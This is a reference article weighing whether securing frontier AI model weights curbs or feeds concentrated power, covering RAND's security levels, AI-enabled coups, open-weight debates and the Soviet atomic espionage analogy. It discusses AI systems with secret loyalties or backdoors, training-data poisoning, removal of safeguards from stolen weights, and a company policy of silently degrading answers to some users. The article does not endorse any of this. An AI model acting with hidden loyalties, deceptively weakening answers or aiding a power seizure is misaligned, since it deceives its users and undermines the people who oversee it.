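# Whether securing frontier AI model weights reduces or increases the risk of concentrated power

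## Model weights, the people who might misuse them, and what concentrated power means

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and a handful of companies build them. A model's weights are a very large file of numbers that stores what the model has learned. Anyone who copies that file and has enough computers can run the model without its maker's consent. Companies and governments therefore invest in weight security, which means measures to stop people from copying, altering or using the weights without authorisation. Most of this effort is aimed at foreign spies, criminals and disloyal staff. Some researchers worry instead that a few executives or officials will use the best AI to gain unchecked power over everyone else. They disagree about whether securing the weights reduces or increases this danger.

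### What weights are, and why a copy is enough

A neural network, the kind of program behind today's general-purpose AI, passes data through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, stored as a number called a weight. In training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the model's output with the output it should have given and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. The weights are more or less what the developer gets for that money.

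A thief who copies the weights avoids the cost of training the model. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, listed only two other things the thief would need. One is computing power to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent for about 750 words. The other is the architecture, the plan of how the layers fit together, which is harder to protect than the weights and which a thief might infer from the structure of the file. In practice the thief also needs software that loads the file and people who can keep the system running, but both are much easier to get than a trained model is to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts stolen weights, which can be used immediately, with a stolen training method, which is worth little to someone without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out.

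The amount of work someone can get from a model's weights depends on how many chips they have. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives a rough calculation for 2030. It assumes that the largest AI company's chips will perform about 10²³ operations per second and that the human brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷. If AI systems were as efficient as brains, the company could run between a million and ten billion human-equivalent workers at once. A thief with the same model but only one room of chips could run a tiny fraction of that number.

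A copy also frees its user from the maker's rules. Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, but that behavior is stored in the weights, and further training can undo it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that someone who obtains the weights could strip the safeguards and distribute an unconstrained version at scale. Such a version is usually called a guardrail-free or "helpful-only" model. Developers would also have such models. Davidson and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that it trains its research-only models not to refuse, even where the answer would be unsafe.

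### How people come to use a model they did not build

Most people use a frontier model as customers, sending requests over the internet to the company's computers and receiving answers. The weights stay on those computers. The company can monitor requests, block some of them, change the model and cut a customer off. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data, without giving them the weights.

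Structured access gives selected outsiders more access to a model than customers get, under conditions the company sets. The main example is pre-release testing by government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The conditions can be restrictive. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but could not properly test the final configuration, and the public had to rely on the company's assurance that the model was safe to release.

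A developer can also publish a model's weights for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model. Users can then run, study and adapt it on their own machines without sending private data to anyone. They can also remove its safeguards, and the developer can no longer see what they do. Bengio and colleagues stress that publication is irreversible. Even if a website takes the file down, nobody can recall the copies that people have already made.

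Theft gives the thief roughly what publication gives the public, only without the public. The models that companies keep closed are on average more capable than the published ones, and a thief, unlike a lawful developer, has no reputation, customers or regulator to worry about. (Distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the outputs of another, copies part of the ability and leaves the weights where they are.)

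Employees of the company may not need any of these routes. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), internal models make a malicious insider more dangerous because the models are worth stealing and are powerful tools for doing other damage.

### RAND's five security levels

The common scale for weight security comes from RAND, which interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It then listed 38 methods of attack, from exploiting ordinary software flaws to bribery, extortion, armed break-in and military takeover, and estimated how feasible each method was for each class. It also defined a security level (SL) to match each class, with each level adding measures to those of the levels below it.

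| Level | Attacker it is meant to withstand | Rough size of the operation | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login; a log of who had access |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on staff laptops; compulsory outside security reviews |
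| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with fewer resources but real access | Multi-party authorisation; software interfaces that make copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; protection of the weights while the chips are using them |
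| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | Weight storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers of security |

Multi-party authorisation requires several people to approve a sensitive action, so that one corrupt or careless employee cannot take it alone. The limit on outgoing data slows theft because frontier weights take up terabytes. At one megabyte per second, copying out a single terabyte takes more than eleven days, which gives defenders time to notice. The experts argued heatedly over this limit, and some thought it both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

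RAND defines the highest security level more cautiously than the others. It says that systems at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart their class of attacker, but only that one could plausibly claim this of a system at SL5. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and expected that a company would need help from the national security community to reach it. The experts also disagreed more about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state. They also disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to the weights, and some insisted on cutting the number to the low tens. Companies vary widely in where they stand on the scale, and some have made no public commitment.

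RAND's scale ranks attackers by their resources and places insiders in the third class, with a senior member of the research team as the example. None of the five definitions describes a chief executive who misuses the model with the company's full authority and all of its chips. When RAND discusses states, it mostly assumes a foreign government stealing in secret, though it warns that a company will find its weights much harder to protect if its own government is willing to use force or hacking at home. A high rating is therefore good evidence that the weights are protected from thieves, but rather weak evidence that the people who control the company can't misuse them.

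### Power concentration and the AI-enabled coup

In this debate, power concentration means that a small group gains large and unchecked power over everyone else. It comes in degrees. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes the extreme case, where a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. It identifies several processes that could lead there and reinforce one another. A group might seize control of institutions or grow rich enough to bypass them, or the public might lose the ability to understand what is happening and act together.

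Large undertakings have always needed many people, and people can refuse to help. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and coups fail when soldiers will not take part. Someone with a large enough AI workforce would no longer have to persuade all these people that the plan was right, or at least tolerable.

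An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of a state by a small group, or even one person, using AI in place of the many human helpers once needed. It is narrower than power concentration. No government today makes all of the world's important decisions, so 80,000 Hours treats the capture of one government as a possible step towards extreme power concentration rather than as equivalent to it. Davidson and colleagues consider the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to stage such a coup, and they think it could happen in established democracies. They have in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They leave open how many leaders would want to seize power. They base their analysis on three risk factors.

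The first is AI that is openly loyal to one leader. Suppose an army, under pressure from a rival country, replaces soldiers with robots and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. The robots will sometimes follow an illegal order that human soldiers might have refused. A president who staffs the civil service with AI systems that are personally obedient gains similar power without any weapons.

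Secret loyalties are harder to see because an AI system that has one appears to serve its institution while it advances the interests of one person or group. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish this from a basic backdoor, which produces bad behaviour only when a certain trigger appears. A secretly loyal system would need no trigger and would work towards its master's goals in many situations. Davidson and colleagues worry most about secret loyalties to company leaders, because a chief executive whose AI systems build the next generation of AI could order them to pass the loyalty on until it reached systems that the government or the army uses.

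Exclusive access means that a few people can use AI far more capable than anyone else's. It can arise between organisations, when one project pulls ahead, and inside an organisation, when its leaders keep the best models for themselves. Some delay before release is already normal. Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. A few months matter little when AI improves at an ordinary pace. But Davidson estimates a 40% chance that software improvements alone would produce three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI takes over AI research. In that case, a four-month lead would resemble the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

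### Whom the lock stops

"Weight security" covers several kinds of protection, and a model can have one without the others. Information security specialists distinguish confidentiality (nobody reads or copies what they should not), integrity (nobody tampers with the system) and availability (the system works when needed). Banerjee and Aarne apply these terms to AI, where stealing the weights breaks confidentiality and planting a backdoor breaks integrity. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) likewise treats weight security as a matter of integrity and confidentiality. Who gains power depends little on availability and a great deal on control of use, meaning who may run the model, on how many chips, for what purpose, and with which safeguards switched on. RAND built its five levels around theft and expressly excluded both integrity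 and the misuse of a model through the company's online interface.

An attacker can corrupt a model through its training data without touching the weight file, so even a perfect defence against copying the weights would not prevent this. Banerjee and Aarne describe an experiment in which Anthropic researchers found that 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

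Each kind of protection affects the concentration of power differently. Confidentiality keeps the weights from outsiders and so preserves any lead the holder has, which can be good or bad depending on the holder. Integrity protections make it harder to give a model secret loyalties, provided they constrain senior people as well as hackers. Controls on use determine whether one person can direct the whole AI workforce to a private task.

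If a company reached SL5, neither a foreign intelligence service nor a criminal gang could copy its best model. But if the company's rules exempted the chief executive, the chief executive could run a version without guardrails on every chip the company owns, and nobody outside would have a comparable model with which to resist or even check what was happening. The security that stopped thieves would then also protect an insider who abused the model, so any assessment of such security should consider whom it stops.

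## The case that weight security reduces concentrated power

Security that leaves a chief executive in full control of a model can still reduce the danger of concentrated power if the people it keeps out would do worse things with it. Supporters of this view need only believe that a company in a democracy answers to more people than the most likely thief does, even if they don't think AI companies are trustworthy.

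Supporters of this view first argue that a stolen copy of a model is not subject to the company's controls on its users, or to the courts, regulators and contracts that restrain the company.

States are the thieves most able to take well-guarded weights and run them at scale. When more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts ranked the field's needs for *AI Security Priorities*, a government strategy to deter theft and sabotage by states ranked first in importance. If the state is an autocracy, no independent court or opposition party limits what it does with the model. A faction of officers who took a copy for themselves would answer to even fewer people.

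In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described what autocrats could do with powerful AI. They would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials. They could read most of the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, or send armed drones to follow individual citizens. They could also give each person an AI companion that spends years shaping that person's opinions. Amodei doubts that other countries could defend themselves if they had nothing comparable.

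He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies. He ranks companies low because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so most of what they would need to do to build an autocracy would be illegal or at least very suspicious. He admits that it is awkward to rank his own industry. He includes the undemocratic countries because their governments could seize data centres that foreign companies had built there and use the AI inside. Protecting weights therefore also means being careful about where a company keeps its own copies.

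### Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the labs

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case most forcefully in a June 2024 series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He thought AI might match human experts at most intellectual work within three or four years. He didn't think stealing GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, would help China much. He most feared the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself, just as such models were about to start improving one another very quickly. China could then use copies of it to develop better AI, and the American lead would disappear even if China had been far behind.

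Aschenbrenner cared about the lead because he thought it would give the United States time to take precautions. With a lead of one or two years, he argued, it could spend an extra six months making its systems safe or developing defences against newly invented weapons. With a lead of only one or two months, both countries would race and skip such precautions. Even a few months' advantage in the most advanced AI might be militarily decisive, so the race could end with one authoritarian party dominating everyone else.

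Aschenbrenner accepted the objection that strict security slows research, and described this as a collective action problem. A lab that alone accepts a 10% slowdown may lose to its competitors, so each lab has a reason not to. But the United States does better if all its labs work at 90% speed and keep their results than if they work at full speed and China takes everything. He wanted isolated data centres guarded like military bases, intensive vetting of staff, and approval from several people before any code runs. He thought this would be possible only with the government's help.

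Aschenbrenner's historical example is the race for the atomic bomb. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and others persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements suggesting that graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. The German physicist Walther Bothe then got the same measurement wrong and had no published figure to check it against. The German project turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner considers a fatal mistake. This is a good example of secrecy keeping a weapon from a dictatorship, but it fits weight security less well because Fermi withheld knowledge rather than a finished machine. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought it more urgent to protect research secrets than weights.

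His description is now partly out of date. He wrote that the labs could barely keep out amateurs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) says that by December 2026 security reviews had placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below the third of five levels. That is better, but still far from what he wanted.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) favors a more limited form of weight security. It recommends protecting weights from terrorists and from employees who might leak them for ideological reasons, but calls protection from a superpower implausible. It estimates that more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. Keeping weights from a superpower would mean removing these researchers, which would send their skills abroad, and moving the remaining staff somewhere isolated. The paper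 also says that publicly releasing weights that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction could be far worse than a rival superpower stealing them.

That is a serious reason to protect weights, but it mostly concerns destruction. A terrorist group that used a stolen model to make a pathogen could kill a great many people without gaining the power to govern. The argument about concentrated power depends on theft by someone who could use the model to rule, which means theft by states.

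### Amodei on authoritarian governments

Amodei drew the same distinction in a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026, after technology companies signed a letter supporting open-weight models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes the letter. His main worry is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the United States has, and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress their own people. His second is the use of AI for cyberattacks and biological attacks. He says that the Chinese Communist Party is the most capable threat but not the only one. His main worry applies whether or not a model's weights are public, because the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and Ministry of State Security.

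The July statement is about who would hold the power, and it doesn't discuss the theft of weights. If China trained a model with its own chips and researchers, better security at American AI companies would not have stopped it. Amodei proposes restricting chip sales, acting against distillation and requiring safety tests. His argument supports weight security only if we also assume that American models are ahead, because stealing them would then be a faster way to reach the outcome he fears, and good security would prevent the theft.

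He had asked for such security a month earlier, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He proposed requiring companies with advanced models to protect their weights to a strong standard, regularly test their own defences and work with the government against major attackers. The same list included compulsory testing by outsiders, prompt reports of safety incidents, and a government power to block or reverse a model's release. That power would be much less useful if someone had already stolen the model.

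### Rules that depend on knowing where the copies are

A second argument for weight security is that oversight of a model does not extend to stolen copies. A government can order a company to withdraw a model, but the company can withdraw only the copies it controls. Usage logs do not record what happens on a thief's machines. An audit that finds no hidden loyalty in the official version does not show whether a version retrained elsewhere has one. This argument should appeal even to people who distrust the lawful holder, because the rules meant to restrain that holder do not cover stolen copies either.

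Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, worked through the problem for treaties between states. Suppose two governments agree not to use a certain model to design weapons. To check this, inspectors must know about every copy that is running, and every one of those copies must be under the agreed oversight. Scher and Thiergart considered several ways to meet the first condition:

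- Developers could encrypt the weights so that only certain chips can read them, but those chips may not be secure enough.
- A small, essential part of the model could run only in a monitored data centre, so that no copy would work without it. This is speculative, since it fails if anyone can rebuild the missing part.
- Governments could control what nearly all the world's AI chips are able to run. This would be very difficult, and probably infeasible for a model small enough to run on consumer hardware.
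- The weights could stay in the data centre where the developer trained them, or in a few such places, under close watch.

They found the last option the most promising and estimated that it would take one to five years to develop. In a list of measures that governments should start early, they wrote that strong weight security "may be the only chance to monitor inference" (the running of a trained model).

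The situation is also hard to repair afterwards. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that a developer who deletes a dangerous model may have no way to prove it to other states. Training typically involves many copies of the weights on different hardware, and developers save many versions. Even the largest open models would fit on an ordinary portable drive. *The Closing Window* therefore recommends that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, other states should at least monitor what its developer runs and whether anyone moves the weights out. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) likewise calls for governments to verify weight security rather than take a developer's word for it, and combines weight security with structured access and limits on publishing the most dangerous models.

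This argument seems stronger than the comparison between holders because it doesn't require judging who is virtuous. But it has limits. Some oversight works without tracking files. Scher and Thiergart think that governments could set up whistleblower protections and interviews with AI staff in less than a year, and both could expose a violation whether or not the weights are secure. Knowing which building the weights are in also isn't enough if inspectors can't get inside.

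The argument also requires unusually demanding security. Scher and Thiergart say it must hold against the developer and the country that hosts the data centre, either of which might want to keep a secret copy. *The Closing Window* notes that a developer could extract weights from secure hardware much more easily than an outsider could. A company may therefore keep out every foreign hacker and still fall well short of this standard.

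### The lawful holder and the second holder

The comparison between holders assumes that the lawful holder faces stronger checks than the thief. That is very plausible for an American company and the Chinese government today, but it is less clear that it will remain true, because the AI could weaken the checks. Amodei ranks democratic governments second on his list for this reason. Democracies have safeguards against turning their armies and intelligence services on their own citizens, but AI tools need so few operators that a government might get around those safeguards. He also doubts that ordinary corporate governance can control AI companies, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he worries that soon neither governments nor companies can safely be trusted with full control of AI. Boards and parliaments can't restrain uses of AI they don't know about, and Davidson and colleagues add that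 company leaders might conceal how capable their internal models are, since no law required disclosure when they wrote in 2025.

Another difficulty is that theft copies the weights, so the original holder keeps the model and the thief has it too. Even if the thief is the worse of the two, someone who fears the original holder might welcome a rival to it. Amodei himself says that only comparably powerful AI could defend against AI-driven weapons and cyberattacks. If so, nobody could resist a company or government that had the only powerful model. The bomb project kept the graphite result from Germany, but Soviet spies stole much of its design and helped to end the American monopoly by 1949. People still argue about whether that made the world safer.

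The best reply is that a second holder of this kind might restrain the first abroad but not at home. Amodei imagines several rival powers with powerful models, none able to defeat the others. Each could still repress its own population, which would have no such AI to defend itself. A Chinese copy of an American model might deter the United States from attacking China, but it would not protect Americans from a president who was misusing the original, and it would make things worse for dissidents in China. The theft might also weaken the checks on the first holder, because its army could respond with the hasty automation that Davidson and colleagues fear.

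Defenders can also argue that if more people should have the capability, theft is a poor way to choose them, because it favours whoever has the most skilful spies. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to share their general reasoning and planning abilities with the public where this is safe, and otherwise with many of their own employees, their auditors, and both the executive and the legislature. They also want security that binds even the most senior insiders. Lawful sharing can begin with a few people and expand, whereas a theft can't be reversed.

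This reply is convincing only if the sharing happens. A leader who has already used a model to escape control has no reason to let a parliament or an auditor use it, and strong security would help keep it from them. For the reply to hold, the audits and shared access must be in place early, while courts and legislators can still force the holder to accept them.

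## The case that weight security increases concentrated power

Audits and shared access restrain a model's holder only if the holder accepts them or somebody can impose them. People who doubt that either will happen tend to argue that if the person most likely to seize power already controls the best model, securing its weights makes that person stronger by keeping the model from everyone else.

The argument is that AI abilities that could help someone seize power are less dangerous when several independent parties have them, because each party can resist the others. Theft of model weights is one way these abilities spread. Strong security blocks theft, so whoever holds the weights keeps their lead for longer, and everyone else depends on their goodwill in the meantime.

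### How several holders could check one another

Davidson and colleagues write that a small group would struggle to take over a country if everyone had the abilities that help with a coup. In several of the coups they describe, the plotters need AI that is much better than anyone else's.

Suppose an army has replaced many of its soldiers with robots. A group with far better hacking AI than anyone else might find flaws in many kinds of robot at once, disable some and take over the rest. If the army's engineers had equally good AI, they might find and fix the flaws first. Or suppose a company secretly builds weapons. Davidson and colleagues think one leading project's AI could do more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. That advantage would mostly disappear if two or three rivals had similar AI.

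Rival projects would also make secret loyalties easier to detect. When one project is far ahead, no outsider has the expertise to audit its systems, and the army has to buy from it even without an audit. With several comparable projects, one company's AI could help inspect another's, and the government could split its orders among them.

A coup can succeed with very few people if nobody intervenes. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. A plotter who knows that others have comparable AI has more reason to expect them to intervene.

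This argument assumes that AI helps defenders about as much as attackers, which may be wrong. *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp* (Revell, 2026) reports that Amodei disputes that broad access necessarily favours defenders. If ten groups each have a weapon that nobody can defend against, they can threaten one another but can't protect anyone. The groups might also collude.

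### Theft shortens the leader's advantage

Davidson and colleagues expect the number of frontier developers to shrink, because training costs are rising, AI may soon speed up its own development, and governments may merge projects. But they list four reasons why the number might grow. One is that as models become more capable, more people will try to steal them, and successful thefts would spread access. The others are recent history (four groups trained the costliest models between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty have done so since), cheaper ways of catching up, and rising profits. They think these four reasons are weaker overall than the reasons to expect fewer developers. Still, if theft makes monopoly less likely, good security removes one of the few obstacles to it.

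Suppose a company is two years ahead of its nearest rival, and the rival steals the company's best model six months after training ends. The rival is now about six months behind. With perfect security it would still be two years behind, and the company could use that time to extend its lead. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a leader might buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on competitors, or even sabotage them. Jordan considers the extreme case in *Peter Jordan's quick takes*, a series of short forum posts. If nobody could steal a trained model, the first company or country to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work) "could essentially dominate everyone else."

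However, a rival that steals a model gets only the version that existed at the time. If AI research speeds up as much as Davidson and colleagues fear, a six-month-old model could be as far behind as a model that is years old is today. To keep up, the rival would have to steal repeatedly or have enough chips to improve its copy quickly.

### Depending on the holder's permission

While the lead lasts, outsiders can use the best AI only on the holder's terms. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) calls this a "permissioned frontier." Its example is an Anthropic policy that let the company silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers criticised it. Konwinski was less worried by the policy itself than by the company's assumption that it was entitled to adopt it.

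Governments can also interrupt access. In June 2026 the US government cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, as Constantin (2026) recalled in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*. An organisation with its own copy of the model could have kept running it.

Neither case is close to a coup. But a company that can quietly weaken its answers to competitors could do the same to a parliamentary committee investigating it, and a government could cut off an opposition party. It is less clear that weight security is to blame. A company with terrible security would still decide what its customers could do, because they would send their requests to its computers. Customers depend on the company because it keeps the weights closed, and security stops them from ending that dependence by obtaining the weights without permission.

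### Publishing weights and stealing them

The most popular version of this view is about publishing model weights. On 24 July 2026, a group of technology companies issued an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). By early August, 235 companies had signed it, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

The signatories argue that open weights let many organisations build on advanced models, and that the resulting competition keeps the gains from being "concentrated in a few hands." They also say that closed models can be breached, be misused or fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and that each becomes a single point of failure if society relies on only a few of them. They concede that a developer loses control of weights once it has published them, and that modified versions are hard to trace.

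Many of the letter's signatories have commercial reasons to support it. As 吕 (2026) pointed out in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*, an article for the Chinese news site Yicai, Nvidia sells more chips when more people run their own models, and Microsoft gets some protection against depending on a single supplier. That doesn't make their arguments wrong. But the letter is mainly about market power, and letting a hospital change its AI supplier is quite different from protecting against a coup. When Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, endorsed the letter, he made the broader claim that open source prevents the concentration of power.

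*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that most countries can't train a frontier model, so downloading weights that someone else has trained is one of the few ways they can have AI that a foreign company can't switch off. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions (clusters of data centres that rent out computing), and only 30 of those countries offer the specialised chips that AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance, and China has about 15%.

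Restricting open weights may also make AI harder to supervise. Gomes expects people who lose access to turn to unapproved tools, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western rules. As evidence that restrictions push activity out of sight, Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months. This is suggestive, but chips are physical goods under export control, so the case is little guide to what people would do if they couldn't download a model. Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, particularly from extreme capabilities, and claims only that the benefit may be lost if people have no supervised alternative.

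These arguments do not defend theft. The letter's signatories call unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models a legitimate concern. They include Google and OpenAI, which keep their best models closed. Gomes wants the most capable models tied to verified computers so that nobody can copy them without authorisation. Konwinski rejects "openness at all costs" and proposes a publicly supported research centre with access to the best models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) claims only that some models might concentrate a great deal of power if their developers kept them closed.

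Publication also gives weights to different people than theft does. Universities, newspapers, small countries and opposition parties can use published weights, whereas a thief has strong reason to keep stolen ones secret. Someone could accept every argument in the letter and still want RAND's highest security level for any model that its developer had decided not to publish. A few people on AI safety forums have suggested that the world might be safer if the major powers could obtain one another's models. This is a minority position, though its supporters can point to a historical precedent.

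### Theodore Hall and the Soviet atomic bomb

According to a 1997 book described in the Associated Press' *Suspected Spy Tells Story After 50 Years*, Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote a description of the implosion principle in late 1944, and a former Harvard roommate took it to a Soviet agent in New York. Implosion was the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing its core with explosives. In his statements for the book, Hall did not admit to any specific act of espionage, but he wrote that in 1944 he had worried about "the dangers of an American monopoly of atomic weapons" if a depression followed the war.

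Other spies gave similar reasons. The Federation of American Scientists, founded by atomic scientists, collected several of these reasons in 1994. David Greenglass, a technician at Los Alamos, reasoned that two great powers with the bomb would offset each other. Alan Nunn May, who worked on the bomb in Canada, didn't want atomic energy confined to the United States.

They were worse at judging the people who would receive the secrets. Greenglass thought the Soviet leaders were geniuses who used force only with pain in their hearts. According to the Soviet agent's account in Spartacus Educational's *Theodore Hall*, Hall said in 1944 that only the Soviet Union could be trusted with such a weapon. The agent may have been telling Moscow what it wanted to hear, but if his account is accurate, Hall's reasons then were less even-handed than the ones he gave half a century later.

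Soviet spies shortened the American nuclear monopoly, though probably not by much. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Houghton's study of American atomic intelligence found that American experts had expected one no earlier than 1953. Part of that gap was due to bad forecasting, however. The Federation of American Scientists cites some estimates that spying saved the Soviets about two years. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway said that the first Soviet bomb copied the American plutonium design, but that Soviet physicists could have built one without the spies, only more slowly.

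It is hard to find anything the Soviet bomb stopped the United States from doing in those two years. The Federation of American Scientists judged that the West had not been inclined to use its monopoly for risky expansion, let alone a preventive war. Stalin was also hard to intimidate. He said in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves, and he blockaded West Berlin while only the Americans had the bomb. The best case for the spies is probably that the United States might have behaved differently in the Korean War, which began in 1950, if it had still had a monopoly, though nobody can check this.

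The Soviet bomb may have done more over a longer period. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that nuclear weapons can make war less likely between rivals who both have them, as with India and Pakistan. But the Soviet bomb did not stop the United States from developing the hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet Union built its own. The theft also gave Soviet citizens no protection from Stalin, and it gave Americans no more control over their own arsenal, which most members of Congress had not known about during the war.

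The comparison with model weights is weakest on how much work remains after the theft. Hall's paper was closer to a training method than to a finished model. By 1951 the Soviet project involved more than 600,000 people, including about 200,000 mining uranium in Eastern Europe. Its engineers had to close their first plutonium production reactor for a year. Nearly five years passed between Hall's first contact and the Soviet test. A state that already had the chips could start using stolen weights almost at once. Theft would therefore be a much faster check on the leader, but also a much faster way for a dictatorship to gain the same powers.

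Hall could also carry the secret in his head, whereas nobody could memorize terabytes of model weights. RAND notes that the insights behind an AI model can leak through conversations or a glimpse of a screen, while a company can keep the weights on a few secured servers. Someone like Hall today might be able to help a rival even if the weights were perfectly safe, but the rival would still have to train the model.

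Finally, an atomic bomb is of little use for governing because it can't do the work of police and civil servants. AI might be able to, so a second holder could use it to rule its own people as well as to deter its rival.

### Leaks cannot be aimed or recalled

The main objection to relying on theft is that nobody can direct a leak to people who deserve it, or take it back if the recipients prove undeserving. The atomic secrets went to Stalin's government because it had agents in New York. The physicist Niels Bohr had wanted the Allies to approach Stalin openly, hoping that both sides would treat the bomb as a common danger. Holloway doubts that Stalin would have seen it that way, but an open approach would at least have let the Allies set conditions and watch how he responded, which they could not do when he got the secrets through espionage.

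*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a developer also cannot monitor, update or shut down a copy of a model that someone else holds.

One reply is that securing the weights leaves the model with whoever happens to run the company or government when AI becomes powerful enough to matter, and that person may not deserve it either. Davidson and colleagues think the leaders of a successful coup could use AI to stay in power indefinitely, so a leak isn't the only outcome that may be permanent.

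A developer that secures its weights can still share them later, which is a good reason to prefer security under uncertainty. But the developer decides whether to share them, and people who argue that security concentrates power distrust the developer.

Davidson and colleagues list theft among the things that might prevent a monopoly, but they don't conclude that security should be weaker. Someone who thinks no law or institution could ever force the holder of the weights to share has a better reason to hope for a leak. But that person must also expect the thief to be able and willing to protect the people the holder threatens.

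## The view that the answer depends on who holds the weights

On the conditional view, the effect of weight security on the concentration of power depends on who has the weights, who would steal them, and whether the security also restrains the people in charge. People who hope for a leak tend to imagine a chief executive planning a coup and a thief who would help to stop it, while people who fear one tend to imagine a company that more or less obeys the law and a thief who works for a dictator. They may both be right about the case they have in mind.

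80,000 Hours says in a footnote that better security at AI companies would leave advanced AI in fewer hands for longer, but would also hinder staff and spies who wanted to plant secret loyalties in a model or use it to take power. It expects the protection against insiders to matter more, so it thinks security would reduce power concentration overall. It offers no numbers, and by the same reasoning, security that stopped only outsiders would increase power concentration.

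### A formula for the risk

A simple formula makes the disagreement easier to see. It is this reference's own illustration, and the numbers are examples, not estimates. Suppose one company or government holds the best model and one outsider might steal it. Four quantities matter:

- *q* is the chance that the outsider steals the weights.
- *h* is the chance that the holder seizes power if nobody else has the model.
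- *c* is the amount by which a second possessor lowers that chance.
- *t* is the chance that the thief seizes power after stealing the model.

If there is no theft, the risk that somebody seizes power is simply *h*. If there is a theft, the holder's chance falls to *h* − *c*, but the thief now has a chance *t*, so the total is about *h* − *c* + *t*. (Adding the two chances slightly overstates the total if both seizures could happen, but by less than a tenth of a percentage point in either example in the table below.) Theft happens with probability *q*, so the overall risk *R* is:

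*R* = (1 − *q*)*h* + *q*(*h* − *c* + *t*) = *h* + *q*(*t* − *c*)

Better security lowers *q*. This reduces *R* if *t* is greater than *c*, because a theft then adds more danger than it removes, and increases *R* if *c* is greater than *t*. The table gives an example of each case, with security that cuts the chance of theft from 50% to 10%.

| Example | *h* | *c* | *t* | *R* when *q* is 50% | *R* when *q* is 10% |
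|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous thief | 4% | 1% | 3% | 5.0% | 4.2% |
| Dangerous holder | 10% | 5% | 1% | 8.0% | 9.6% |

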